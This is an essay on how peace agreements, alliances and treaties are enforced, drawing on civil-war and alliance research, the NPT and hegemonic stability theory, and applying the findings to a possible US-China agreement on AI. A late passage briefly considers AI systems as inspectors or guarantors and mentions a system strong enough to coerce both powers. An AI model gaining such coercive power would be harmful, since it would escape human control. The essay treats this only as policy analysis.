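Werner and Yuen (2005) found in *Making and Keeping Peace* that ceasefires between states broke down more often when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. Each side gradually learns from fighting what it could win. If outsiders stop a war early, the terms may not match what each side thinks it could get by continuing the war, and one of them may start fighting again when the pressure eases. The finding doesn't cover civil wars or outside protection after the fighting stops. An outsider that presses for a ceasefire and provides protection afterwards may still leave behind terms that nobody would keep without it.

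Monica Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) finds that in civil wars from 1940 to 2002, fighting was more likely to resume after a negotiated settlement than after one side had won, and that rebel victories were especially stable. Fortna found that victory cut the risk of another war by roughly 70 to 90 per cent, though the estimate was much less certain after 1989. Victory solves the commitment problem by leaving only one army. But waiting for it can mean years more of war, and a losing side may have good reason to fear massacre. Walter accepts that a quick victory sometimes leads to fewer deaths than a settlement.

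Peacekeepers can also make an unresolved dispute easier to live with. According to *Peacekeeping*, an article in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, the hope that their presence makes a political settlement more likely is mostly wishful thinking. Cyprus fits this view. UN troops arrived in 1964, war broke out in 1974, and the island was still divided half a century later.

### Peace without a guarantor

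Many civil wars end without an agreement. The violence declines, the front lines settle and the armed groups remain. Wagner (2026), in *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, reports that nearly half of these informal endings brought no renewed civil war, and that a third lasted for the long term. Even where war returned, the peace had often lasted a decade or more. Wagner concludes that outside guarantors are not always needed, because a balance of power can be enough to restrain both sides.

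More than half of the informal endings led to renewed war, so they are not obviously safer than formal ones. Kane cites a study of 216 peace agreements, 58 per cent of which ended the violence for at least five years, but the figures for formal and informal endings cover different periods and may not be comparable. Wagner still considers formal settlements better where they are possible.

These cases narrow the scope of Walter's theory more than they contradict it. When a war ends informally, the rebels usually keep their weapons and often run their own territory, so they can still fight back if attacked. Such a peace can be self-enforcing, much as a peace between states can.

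Formal agreements can achieve some of this by dividing power. Hartzell and Hoddie, whose work Kane reviews, studied 38 settlements from 1945 to 1998 and found that peace lasted longer where the agreement shared control of the army or gave groups their own territory. They found no such effect for sharing seats in the central government. A minister can be removed more quickly than a region's own security forces.

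### Fewer peacekeepers

The supply of outside protection is shrinking. Dwyer counted 104,503 UN soldiers and police in early 2016. Wagner says the number in 2026 is 40 per cent lower than a decade earlier, and that at the end of 2025 the UN announced a further cut of 25 per cent. On these figures, about 47,000 would remain. The United States and China together provide half of the peacekeeping budget, and Wagner says both increasingly fail to pay what they owe.

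If Fortna's estimates are right, more civil wars will resume as missions leave. Wagner expects some to end informally instead. Parties deciding whether to disarm will also have more reason to doubt that the UN would stay, so the cuts could weaken promises even where no mission has closed.

### Bosnia after Dayton

The war in Bosnia killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. The Dayton agreement kept the country together but divided it into two regions. The Federation, whose people are mainly Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats, got 51 per cent of the land, and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska got 49. By Werner and Yuen's reasoning the peace should have been fragile, since NATO bombing and American pressure helped stop the war while Serb forces were retreating. But by then the front lines had moved, and each side held roughly what the agreement gave it.

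Dayton also let the former enemies keep their armies, putting off the step that Walter considers most dangerous. About 60,000 NATO-led troops separated them. A 1996 agreement limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of the two regions and of neighbouring Croatia and Yugoslavia. Bosnia merged its armies only in 2006, after ten years of foreign protection. Outside officials supervised the arms limits until the end of 2014, then left Bosnia and its neighbours to run the inspections themselves.

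Far fewer foreign soldiers now guard the peace in Bosnia. A European Union force took over from NATO in 2004 and later shrank to about 600 soldiers, though the EU added some 500 after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A force that small could not stop a war, so its value depends on whether European governments would send more troops. The UN Security Council also has to renew the force's mandate every year, and Russia could veto the renewal.

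Bosnia's politics depend more heavily on outsiders. Since 1997 a foreign official, the High Representative, has had the power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. In 2008 the governments overseeing the agreement set conditions for closing the office, but it was still open at the end of 2025.

In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, to a year in prison and a six-year ban from politics for defying the High Representative. The region's parliament responded by barring the national police and courts from its territory, and the EU reinforced its peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Bosnia's constitutional court overturned the new laws, Dodik lost his office after a failed appeal, and in November his ally Siniša Karan narrowly won the election to replace him.

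Kumek and colleagues count Dayton as a success because war had not returned fifteen years later. Its military side has probably become self-enforcing, since nobody in Bosnia has a separate army ready to fight and raising one would take time, but the political bargain has not. Bosnian institutions stopped Dodik, but they were partly enforcing a foreign official's decisions, and European troops were arriving at the time. The High Representative's powers may also discourage compromise, because local leaders can hold out for everything they want and leave an outsider to impose a solution. Nobody can be sure how the parties would behave without supervision until it ends, and both its critics and its defenders have reason to be nervous about ending it.

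### When a limit on AI amounts to disarmament

An AI agreement would create the problem that Walter describes if it left a country unable to respond to a breach. A country that had dismantled its chips and dispersed its researchers would be like a rebel army that had handed in its weapons. A country that stopped training new models but kept its data centres and staff could restart if the other side cheated, so it would need less outside protection. This is fortunate, because it is hard to see who could protect the United States or China from the other. Walter found that letting each side keep weapons the other could see made both feel safer, which is an argument for keeping the chips under inspection rather than destroying them. A long pause could still turn into disarmament if the researchers moved to other work and the chips became obsolete. If a country needed two years to restart, for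 example, it could do little about a rival that could break out in one. The MIRI draft comes closer to disarmament than Plan A does, because it would also restrict research, possibly for decades.

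## Guarantees and alliances between states

A guarantee between states is only as strong as the guarantor's own interest in keeping it. Rebels who disarm can sometimes rely on a guarantor much stronger than they or their government. A state that wants protection from another state has to rely on other states, which nobody can force to keep their word. A second guarantor could promise to punish the first for failing to act, but then someone would have to hold the second to its promise. However many guarantors are added, the last one would have to act without being forced to.

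Britain, Prussia and other powers guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium in 1839 and of Luxembourg in 1867. Germany, which had taken over Prussia's promises, invaded Luxembourg on 2 August 1914 and Belgium two days later. Britain went to war over Belgium but did nothing for Luxembourg. The British government argued that the powers had guaranteed Luxembourg collectively, so none of them had to act alone. The treaties were worded differently, but Britain also had a different interest in Belgium, whose ports lay close to its own coast.

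A guarantor's threat deters less when states doubt that the guarantor will act. In the arms-limit game, a state gains 2 by cheating on a complier, so a penalty of 3 deters it only if it thinks the guarantor is more than two-thirds likely to impose the penalty. Adding guarantors may not help, because each can hope that another will act. Suppose that one guarantor is enough to save a settlement, and that it would lose half as much by acting as by letting the settlement fail. A lone guarantor would act. If there are two, and neither knows what the other will do, the standard prediction is that each acts half the time, so nobody acts in 25 per cent of cases. With five guarantors, nobody acts in 42 per cent.

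### How often allies keep their promises

The first statistical studies, in 1980, measured how often states joined their allies' wars and found that they did so only about a quarter of the time. But many of those allies had promised only to consult or to stay neutral. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) instead compared what each state did with what it had promised. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the same approach and extended the period to 2003. The table gives their results as Storm (2023) reports them in *Measuring alliance reliability*.

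| Study | Wars between | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816 and 1944 | Defence, offence and non-aggression | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816 and 2003 | All kinds | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816 and 2003 | Defence only | 41% |

Most of the decline came after 1945. Storm's counts are consistent with allies keeping about 36 of 59 defence promises before that year and 6 of 43 afterwards.

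Storm doubts that allies became so unreliable. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a defence promise as kept only if the ally joined the war, which means sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, an American ally. The United States sent warships, escorted supply convoys and gave Taiwan new missiles. The islands held out, but the study counts this as a broken promise. By this measure, the United States kept none of its five promises, but two of them come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when it had commitments to both sides. The study also leaves out attacks by non-state groups, such as those of 11 September 2001, which led NATO to invoke its mutual defence clause for the only time.

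Wars are also an unrepresentative test of alliances, because an enemy has most reason to attack a state whose allies look doubtful. Suppose that 100 states have defence pacts. Eighty have firm allies, who would help nine times out of ten, and twenty have doubtful allies, who would help one time in five. If enemies attack 10 of the states with firm allies and 15 of those with doubtful ones, allies help in 12 wars out of 25, or 48 per cent. If enemies had attacked all 100, allies would have helped in 76. This bias has probably grown, since war tested 53 per cent of the defence pacts in force before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those in force between 1945 and 2003.

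Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their alliance promises. Leeds had expected this because they lose less by doing so. Nieman and Gibler object that democracies mostly live in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on their alliances. Their objection does not apply to the result for major powers, which is more troubling for an agreement between the United States and China.

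### Why alliances end early

Most alliances never face a war, but many end before they should. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) tracks 304 two-member alliances, formed between 1816 and 1989, through the end of 2001.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke it or left early | 105 | 35% |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 25% |
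| It ran its full term | 47 | 15% |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11% |
| Still in force, or renewed on the same main terms | 44 | 14% |

The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average. Leeds and Savun argue that states sign when the benefits exceed the costs, so an alliance becomes fragile when the conditions at signing change. The risk of an early end was 88 per cent higher once either member's share of world power had risen or fallen by more than a tenth. A marked change in either member's system of government raised the risk by 53 per cent, and a large drop in the threat from outside raised it by 62 per cent, though the latter estimate depends on how large a drop has to be to count. The risk more than tripled when a member found a new ally, but Leeds and Savun think this figure is misleading because a state that already wants to leave may look for a new partner first.

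The risk that a member would break an alliance was 62 per cent lower when the alliance also covered other matters, such as trade. Formal ratification had no similar effect. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were broken more often, which surprised Leeds and Savun.

These findings suggest that linking an AI agreement to trade would protect it better than formal ratification would. However, states that already have good relations may be more likely to link issues, so part of the effect may come from those relations. Advanced AI could also change a country's share of world power by a tenth much faster than industrial or population growth usually does.

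### Terms that lengthen peace between enemies

Allies normally share an enemy, but the parties to an AI agreement would be rivals, so ceasefires between states that have just fought each other are a closer parallel. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) used survival analysis and found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, after allowing for how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and how strong the two sides were. The study allowed for these factors because sceptics argue that the terms of a ceasefire only reflect how likely the two sides were to fight again anyway.

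The terms that affected how long peace lasted included demilitarised zones, explicit outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. Fortna argues that such terms make an attack less attractive, show each side what the other intends, and stop accidents from growing into wars. Joint commissions help mainly with accidents and don't need the power to punish anyone.

Fortna's *Peace Time* finds that states usually put more effort into strong terms where peace is hardest to keep. Selection therefore probably makes strong agreements look less effective than they are, as it does with peacekeepers. It would exaggerate their effect if states made them where peace was easiest to keep.

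### Three guarantees compared

Outsiders stood behind each of the following settlements, but they had promised very different things.

| | Locarno, 1925 | Budapest, 1994 | Egypt and Israel, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders promised | Britain and Italy would help whichever side came under attack | The United States, Britain and Russia would respect Ukraine's borders | The United States would arrange observers and give aid |
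| Outside troops in place | Until 1930 | None | Since 1982 |
| How a guarantor could punish a breach | War | No punishment promised | Stopping aid |
| Result | Failed after 10 years | Failed after 19 years | Peace for over 45 years |

At Locarno, Germany, France and Belgium accepted their common borders, and Germany confirmed it would keep its forces out of the Rhineland, the German region next to both neighbours. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in about 20,000 soldiers. Italy was at odds with Britain and France over its invasion of Ethiopia. Many people in Britain thought the Germans were only entering their own territory. The treaty also let each guarantor judge whether a breach required immediate action. French generals overestimated the German force, and France would not move without Britain. The Council of the League of Nations found Germany in breach and did little more.

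Britain had promised to protect France and Germany from each other, so it avoided making military plans with the French and was unready to help them. Any neutral guarantor between the United States and China would have the same difficulty. Walter's work on civil wars also suggests that neutrality can weaken a guarantee, since Britain's bias towards the white settlers in Zimbabwe made its guarantee more reassuring.

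The demilitarized Rhineland had also been a kind of hostage, because France could have marched in if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia. Once German troops had fortified the region, France could no longer do this easily, so a breach that looked small made later breaches harder to punish.

The Budapest Memorandum accompanied Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil, including about 1,900 strategic warheads inherited from the Soviet Union. American diplomats insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The signatories promised to seek help from the UN Security Council only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had never promised to send troops to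 fight, and they responded with sanctions, weapons and money instead.

Historians disagree about whether keeping its nuclear warheads would have protected Ukraine, since Moscow held the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons. But Ukraine's concession was permanent, while the promises it received depended on what three governments would want decades later. A country that destroyed its AI chips in return for assurances would be making the same kind of exchange.

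Egypt and Israel designed their peace settlement so that a breach would be slow and visible. Israel returned the Sinai peninsula, and Egypt agreed to keep only a limited force there and only police near the border. An Egyptian army would have to cross some 200 kilometres of desert to reach Israel, which gives Israel a long time to respond. The Soviet Union opposed a UN force, so the United States organised a separate one, the Multinational Force and Observers. American military aid to Egypt has been about $1.3 billion a year since the 1980s, and Israel receives more.

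The peace between Egypt and Israel survived the 1981 assassination of Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who made it. It also survived an Egyptian government led by the Muslim Brotherhood in 2012–13 and the war in Gaza that began in 2023. American aid cannot explain all of this. Both countries had reason to keep the treaty anyway, because Egypt got its territory back and Israel no longer had to prepare for war with the strongest Arab army. They have also adjusted its terms, as when Israel let Egypt send extra troops into Sinai to fight militants. The American threat to stop the aid is credible because carrying it out would save money, whereas in 1936 Britain would have had to fight a war to keep its promise.

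### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, combines self-enforcement with external enforcement. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire any. In return, they may use civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

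Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material. They audit records, take samples, and install cameras and seals. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, so the agency drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. States can choose whether to accept it.

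The IAEA cannot punish states itself, but its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Each of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can veto such a decision. The treaty is therefore externally enforced against about 185 states, while the five are bound by little except their own interest. Inspectors could not make them disarm, and together they still have more than 11,000 warheads.

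Even against small states, enforcement depends on what the five permanent members of the Security Council want. In 1993 the IAEA reported that North Korea was breaking its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, but the Council imposed sanctions only after it tested a bomb in 2006. China and Russia voted for these sanctions and for much harsher ones in 2017. By 2024 Russia was receiving North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and that year it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

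The treaty has nevertheless coincided with far less proliferation than governments once feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Alliances helped limit the spread. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied heavily on American protection, to give up work towards a bomb.

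### Who could guarantee an AI agreement?

A UN agency modelled on the IAEA could inspect American and Chinese data centres, but it could not punish either country, since both have a veto in the Security Council. Abolishing the veto would not help much, because the UN has no forces of its own. The agency would be more useful for establishing facts. In the earlier example of a response window, a government lost two months arguing over the evidence. A finding by inspectors whom both sides had accepted in advance could shorten that argument, though it would achieve little if no state wanted to act on it, as happened with the League's finding against Germany in 1936.

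The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make chips and chipmaking machines, and together they could impose a real penalty on a cheating country by cutting off its supply. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a country cut off for a year would have a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. But it would keep every chip it already owned, and MIRI expects such stocks to wear out and become obsolete only gradually. The cutoff would therefore barely hinder a breakout that took less than a year.

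The threat would also be one-sided. The four countries might cut off China, as they have partly done under American pressure, but they are unlikely to cut off the United States, which could retaliate. All four rely on it for their defence, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California. Their guarantee would therefore give China little reassurance, and it would reassure the United States less as China's own chip industry grows.

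A coalition of middle powers, such as the European Union, India, Canada and Brazil, would have a strong interest in enforcing the agreement. An AI catastrophe would harm them as much as the two rivals, and they would lose influence if either rival won the race. They could close their markets to the offender's AI services, but this would be difficult because their own companies use those services, and Trump threatened in 2025 to put tariffs on countries that regulate American technology firms. Each member would also be tempted to let the others bear the retaliation, as in the example of the five guarantors. The coalition would be more effective if its members already held something the rivals valued, as the hosts of foreign data centres would under Plan A.

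A future AI system might avoid the regress. Two governments might one day be able to examine such a system and establish how it would respond to a breach, whereas nobody can examine a president's mind to learn whether a promise is sincere. Nobody can yet examine AI systems reliably enough to do this. The agreement's main purpose would be to gain time to learn how to make AI trustworthy, so it could not depend on a trustworthy AI from the start. A system strong enough to coerce both the United States and China would also be the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent.

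AI might serve as an inspector much sooner. It could examine a laboratory's code and records, report only whether the laboratory had followed the rules, and then delete what it had seen. That would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Each government would still have to check that the other had not tampered with the system, and people would have to decide how to punish violations.

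### Enforcing limits on everyone else

None of these candidates could reliably hold the United States and China to an agreement, but the two could probably enforce one on most other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two could bring in nearly all other states, or suppress any threatening AI development outside it. MIRI would use the same kinds of pressure as the Montreal Protocol. Outsiders would get no advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. Members would share the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would get technical help. If an outsider moved towards superintelligence anyway, the draft treaty's sanctions and attacks would apply to it too.

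Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or supervise banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do such research would risk arrest. MIRI includes these rules because even a few emigrants could greatly help a rogue project.

Policing outsiders together could strengthen the agreement between the two states. Suppose joint policing adds 1 a year to each state's payoff in the arms-limit game, so that mutual compliance brings 4 instead of 3. A state that cheats secretly would keep this benefit until it is discovered, so cheating brings 6 instead of 5. If cooperation then collapses and each state gets 1, as before, the lowest discount factor at which compliance is worthwhile falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Leeds and Savun's result for alliances that cover several issues is consistent with this.

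The nuclear precedents are less encouraging than MIRI suggests. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can deal with a state that seeks a dangerous technology. Sanctions impoverished North Korea but did not stop it from building a bomb. Sabotage delayed Iran's programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, but neither removed its scientists' knowledge. The world has lived with a nuclear North Korea for 20 years, but by MIRI's own account, enforcement against superintelligence must not fail even once. If ten countries each had a 1 per cent chance a year of completing a forbidden project, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be 63 per cent.

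The United States and China might also stop working together against outsiders. Russia's veto over North Korea shows that a great power can come to protect a state it once helped to punish. Either country might shield an ally's AI project or hide its own work in the ally's territory, and MIRI warns that members might secretly move research to countries outside the agreement. Threats of force would also work poorly against outsiders with nuclear weapons, such as Russia or India, so the coalition would have to win them over.

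Many governments would object to an AI agreement run by two countries. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it gave five states rights that it denied to others, and an agreement run by two would be more exclusive still. A ceiling that also applied to the two would be fairer than the nuclear rules, which let the five keep their weapons, but that argument would no longer persuade governments that suspected either country of cheating.

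MIRI's rule for leaving the agreement would bind countries very unequally. A departing state would have to spend its year of notice helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still be attacked afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. The United States and China could enforce this rule against almost any other country. If one of the two left, only the other would be strong enough to enforce it, and would have to threaten a nuclear power to do so.

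## Orders that depend on a leading power

An agreement that only one country is strong enough to enforce may fail when that country weakens or loses interest. Scholars have studied this danger mostly in whole international orders, many of which began when one state, or a few, came out of a great war much stronger than the rest. They disagree about what happens to the rules once that advantage is gone.

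### One state that pays for order

Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and orderly world economy needs a hegemon, a state much stronger than the others, and that the order decays as that state declines. The economist Charles Kindleberger set out the main idea in *The World in Depression* (1973), which argues that the slump of the 1930s became so deep because no country kept its market open to other countries' unsold goods, lent abroad in bad times or rescued banks in a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914 but could no longer afford to, while the United States had the money but was unwilling.

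Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, applied a similar argument to military power in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A dominant state's costs tend to rise faster than its income, while its technology spreads to its rivals. Eventually the rules reflect a balance of power that no longer exists, and in the past a great war has usually decided who would write the next ones. Kindleberger, Gilpin and a third founder of the theory, Stephen Krasner, all wrote within years of the collapse of the Bretton Woods monetary system. *International Political Economy* (Cohen 2008) notes that many people thought the collapse marked the beginning of the end of American dominance.

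The theory treats order as something that benefits everyone but that few will pay for. Suppose an open trading system costs 20 a year to maintain and brings the world 60, which countries share in proportion to the size of their economies. A state with 40 per cent of the world economy gets 24, so it will pay the whole cost itself. If its share falls to 30 per cent, it gets only 18 and stops paying.

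But two states with 30 and 25 per cent would get 33 between them and could cover the cost together. Duncan Snidal made this point formally in 1985 and showed that a hegemon's decline can leave everyone better off. Something similar may have happened in the mid-1970s, when, as Bailin (2001) argues in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a group of great powers took over the American role.

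The theory also fits only part of the historical record. Krasner's test, published in 1976, found that it explained how open world trade was in about half of the periods he examined since 1820. It did badly between the world wars, when the United States was the largest economy but raised its tariffs. Kindleberger's distinction between being unable and being unwilling to lead explains that case, but it also weakens the theory, because it means that a country's strength alone predicts little.

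### Institutions that outlast their builder

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that a dominant state makes it easier to build international institutions, but argued that they can survive its decline, partly because they are easier to maintain than to create. Institutions give governments information about one another and save them from negotiating every problem from scratch. They also make it more likely that the same governments will deal with each other again, which makes reciprocity work.

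Suppose an institution costs 40 to set up and 2 a year to run, and governments value next year's costs and benefits at 0.9 of this year's. Building it is worthwhile only if it brings benefits of at least 6 a year, but once it exists, it is worth keeping if they exceed 2. Governments would therefore keep an institution whose benefits fell from 8 to 4 a year when its founder declined, although those lower benefits would not justify building it.

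Keohane's hardest case was oil. The main importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, when the United States no longer had spare oil to send its allies in a crisis. In 1979 the agency did little to stop its members bidding against each other for scarce supplies. When Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, the agency persuaded members to draw on their stocks, and the panic was milder. This supports Keohane only modestly, because stocks were also unusually high that year.

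John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines how a leading power can prepare for its own decline. Dominating other states after winning a great war takes a lot of resources, and they resist as soon as they can. Ikenberry argues that a far-sighted winner instead joins institutions that limit how it may use its power and give weaker states a say. In return, they accept an order that suits it and will still suit it when it is weaker. His best example is the American-led order after 1945, including NATO, where American troops and a joint command made it harder for the United States to abandon its allies or bully them.

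Institutions that restrain a powerful state are an answer to the commitment problem that makes a rising state's promises hard to believe. Critics such as Randall Schweller reply that institutions restrain a very strong state only when little is at stake. The evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns the last two years.

### Vienna and Versailles

The settlement of 1815, which ended the Napoleonic Wars, lasted much longer than that of 1919, which ended the First World War.

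| | 1815 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the loser included? | France took part in the Congress of Vienna and rejoined the great powers in 1818 | Germany could only comment in writing, and joined the League of Nations in 1926 |
| Did the enforcers stay? | Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance against France | The US Senate rejected the treaty, and an Anglo-American guarantee to France lapsed |
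| How did power move? | Slowly, until the rise of Prussia in the 1860s | Quickly, as Germany recovered beside weak new states |
| Was there a forum for revision? | The allies agreed to hold regular meetings | The League could advise members to revise treaties but never did so to any effect |

After Napoleon's brief return in 1815, the victors made France pay 700 million francs and kept an army of up to 150,000 men there. But they withdrew the army after three years instead of the permitted five and gave France a seat at their meetings, so French governments had something to lose by attacking the settlement.

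The 1919 winners cut Germany's reparations in 1924 and 1929, and ended them almost entirely in 1932. They made most of these concessions late and outside the League, so German nationalists could present them as victories for defiance. By 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the remaining enforcers would not fight over terms that many of their own citizens thought unfair.

Two cases cannot show which of the four differences mattered most, since all four favoured 1815. The years after 1945 add some evidence. West Germany and Japan recovered even faster than Germany had in the 1920s, yet neither challenged the order, which the winners had brought them into and American troops stayed to enforce. This suggests that a settlement can survive a large shift in power if it includes the losers and the enforcers remain, though the Soviet threat and nuclear weapons also discouraged another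 war. The 1815 settlement also fits hegemonic stability theory poorly, because Britain dominated the seas but no single state dominated Europe.

### How long the Concert of Europe worked

The great powers' habit of managing Europe together after 1815 became known as the Concert of Europe. Historians who identify it with the regular congresses give it about eight years, because Britain broke with its partners at Verona in 1822. Those who identify it with restraint among the great powers date its end to the Crimean War, which Britain and France entered against Russia in 1854. It was the first war between great powers in Europe for nearly forty years. Robert Jervis took a position between the two, describing the Concert as strong until the early 1820s and weaker afterwards.

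The more important dispute is whether the Concert caused the calm. Paul Schroeder argued in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) that the powers had learned new rules and restrained themselves. Korina Kagan replied in 1997 that they pursued their own interests as usual in the crises over the declining Ottoman Empire, where the Concert should have mattered most. Branislav Slantchev argued in 2005 that the 1815 settlement enforced itself without a change in the powers' motives, because its territorial terms satisfied each power well enough that enough of them would defend it against any challenger.

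Russia's behaviour shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. In 1821, after the Greeks revolted and the Ottomans hanged the Orthodox patriarch, Tsar Alexander I had a popular reason for war but held back when Austria and Britain urged him to. In 1828 his successor, Nicholas I, went to war, then made peace on terms that left the Ottoman Empire standing. Schroeder could point to the restraint and Kagan to the war, while Slantchev could argue that Russia had calculated how much the other powers would tolerate. Slantchev's account needs the fewest assumptions, but it cannot easily explain the Crimean War unless the incentives had changed by then.

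### How organisations die

Modern orders work largely through international organisations, many of which have not lasted. Of 561 that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 no longer existed by 2015, and those had lasted only 23 years on average. Nearly half of the 218 had merged into another organisation or been replaced by a successor, so cooperation often continued under a new name. Organisations with many members and technical tasks lasted longer, while security bodies were the most likely to end without a replacement. Large organisations have seldom ended, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts 21 cases since 1815.

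Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds in *What Kills International Organizations?* that outside shocks are a leading reason international organisations end. Roughly a quarter of the organisations in existence ended in the 1930s, and a slightly larger share in the 1940s. This fits Gilpin's view that great wars break international orders better than the view that orders decay slowly.

An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations since 1950 and found about 52 per cent alive and functioning, 10 per cent dead and 38 per cent "zombies", which keep their offices open but make no real progress on their goals. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988, went eighteen years without a full meeting. Gray finds that organisations able to attract good staff and let them make policy are more likely to stay alive.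 Causation could run partly the other way, since good staff avoid a failing organisation.

### Why states leave, and what their leaving does

States withdrew from international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, with no rising trend, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). States that leave tend to hold views far from those of the other members and are often losing power relative to them. A declining state has reason to press its demands now, because its bargaining position will get worse. Withdrawal is therefore usually a form of bargaining. States carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back.

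An earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), followed 532 organisations, of which 136 died. An ordinary member's exit made no clear difference to an organisation's survival. Of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, five died. None of the twelve organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, and it later rejoined six.

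The article also concludes that losing a powerful member may help an organisation survive. The statistical support is weak. The estimated effect would cut the risk of an organisation ending practically to zero, probably only because no organisation in the data ended in the year after a powerful member announced it was leaving. The case histories are more persuasive. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and reformed. The reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, but Britain left in 2012 and eight other countries followed within five years.

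The exit of a founding member is more dangerous. By the article's estimate, an organisation is about five times as likely to die in the year after a founder leaves, though the plausible range runs from about 1.4 times to 20. Some founders leave because the organisation is already failing, as happened with the Warsaw Pact, so leaving does not cause all of the increase. The League of Nations had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946.

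### What has continued without the United States

Since January 2025 the United States has left or begun to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), the Paris Agreement on climate change and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal organisations to which the country belongs, so the retreat is smaller than the total suggests. The United States is staying in the UN and the World Bank, where it has a veto or the largest vote.

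Keohane wrote about a hegemon that was growing weaker but still took part. Here, as in Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, the leading state remains very strong but has changed its mind about taking part. This is a harder test for institutions than the case Keohane considered.

The WHO has kept going with much less money. Its budget for 2026–27 fell by 21 per cent to $4.2 billion, and 2,371 of the 9,401 people it employed at the start of 2025 have gone, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied in September that it was in crisis and ruled out a new round of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). Two former insiders, Sheikh and Ren (2026), in *Are WHO Member States Ready For Fundamental Change?*, still write of an "ongoing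 financial crisis" and doubt that governments want the reforms needed.

No new leading power has made up for the WHO's loss of American funding. China promised the WHO another $500 million over five years in May 2025, but 17 months later 林 could find no record of any payment. China now owes the largest compulsory contribution, though its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). WHO members still adopted a pandemic treaty without the United States in May 2025, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suspect that they could not have agreed on it if the United States had taken part.

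The climate talks have also continued. The November 2025 summit was the first without an American delegation (Carbon Brief, *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?*, 2025). A year later, in Antalya, governments adopted many separate decisions but failed to agree on the main political text. It lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung, writing for an advocacy group for developing countries, blame the EU for the failure, since it had insisted on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026).

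The American absence may have contributed to the failure, since the EU and the United States used to lead the talks together, as PISM's *COP30* notes. But this American government would hardly have supported a text on giving up fossil fuels. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 also ended without a formal agreement, although President Barack Obama attended.

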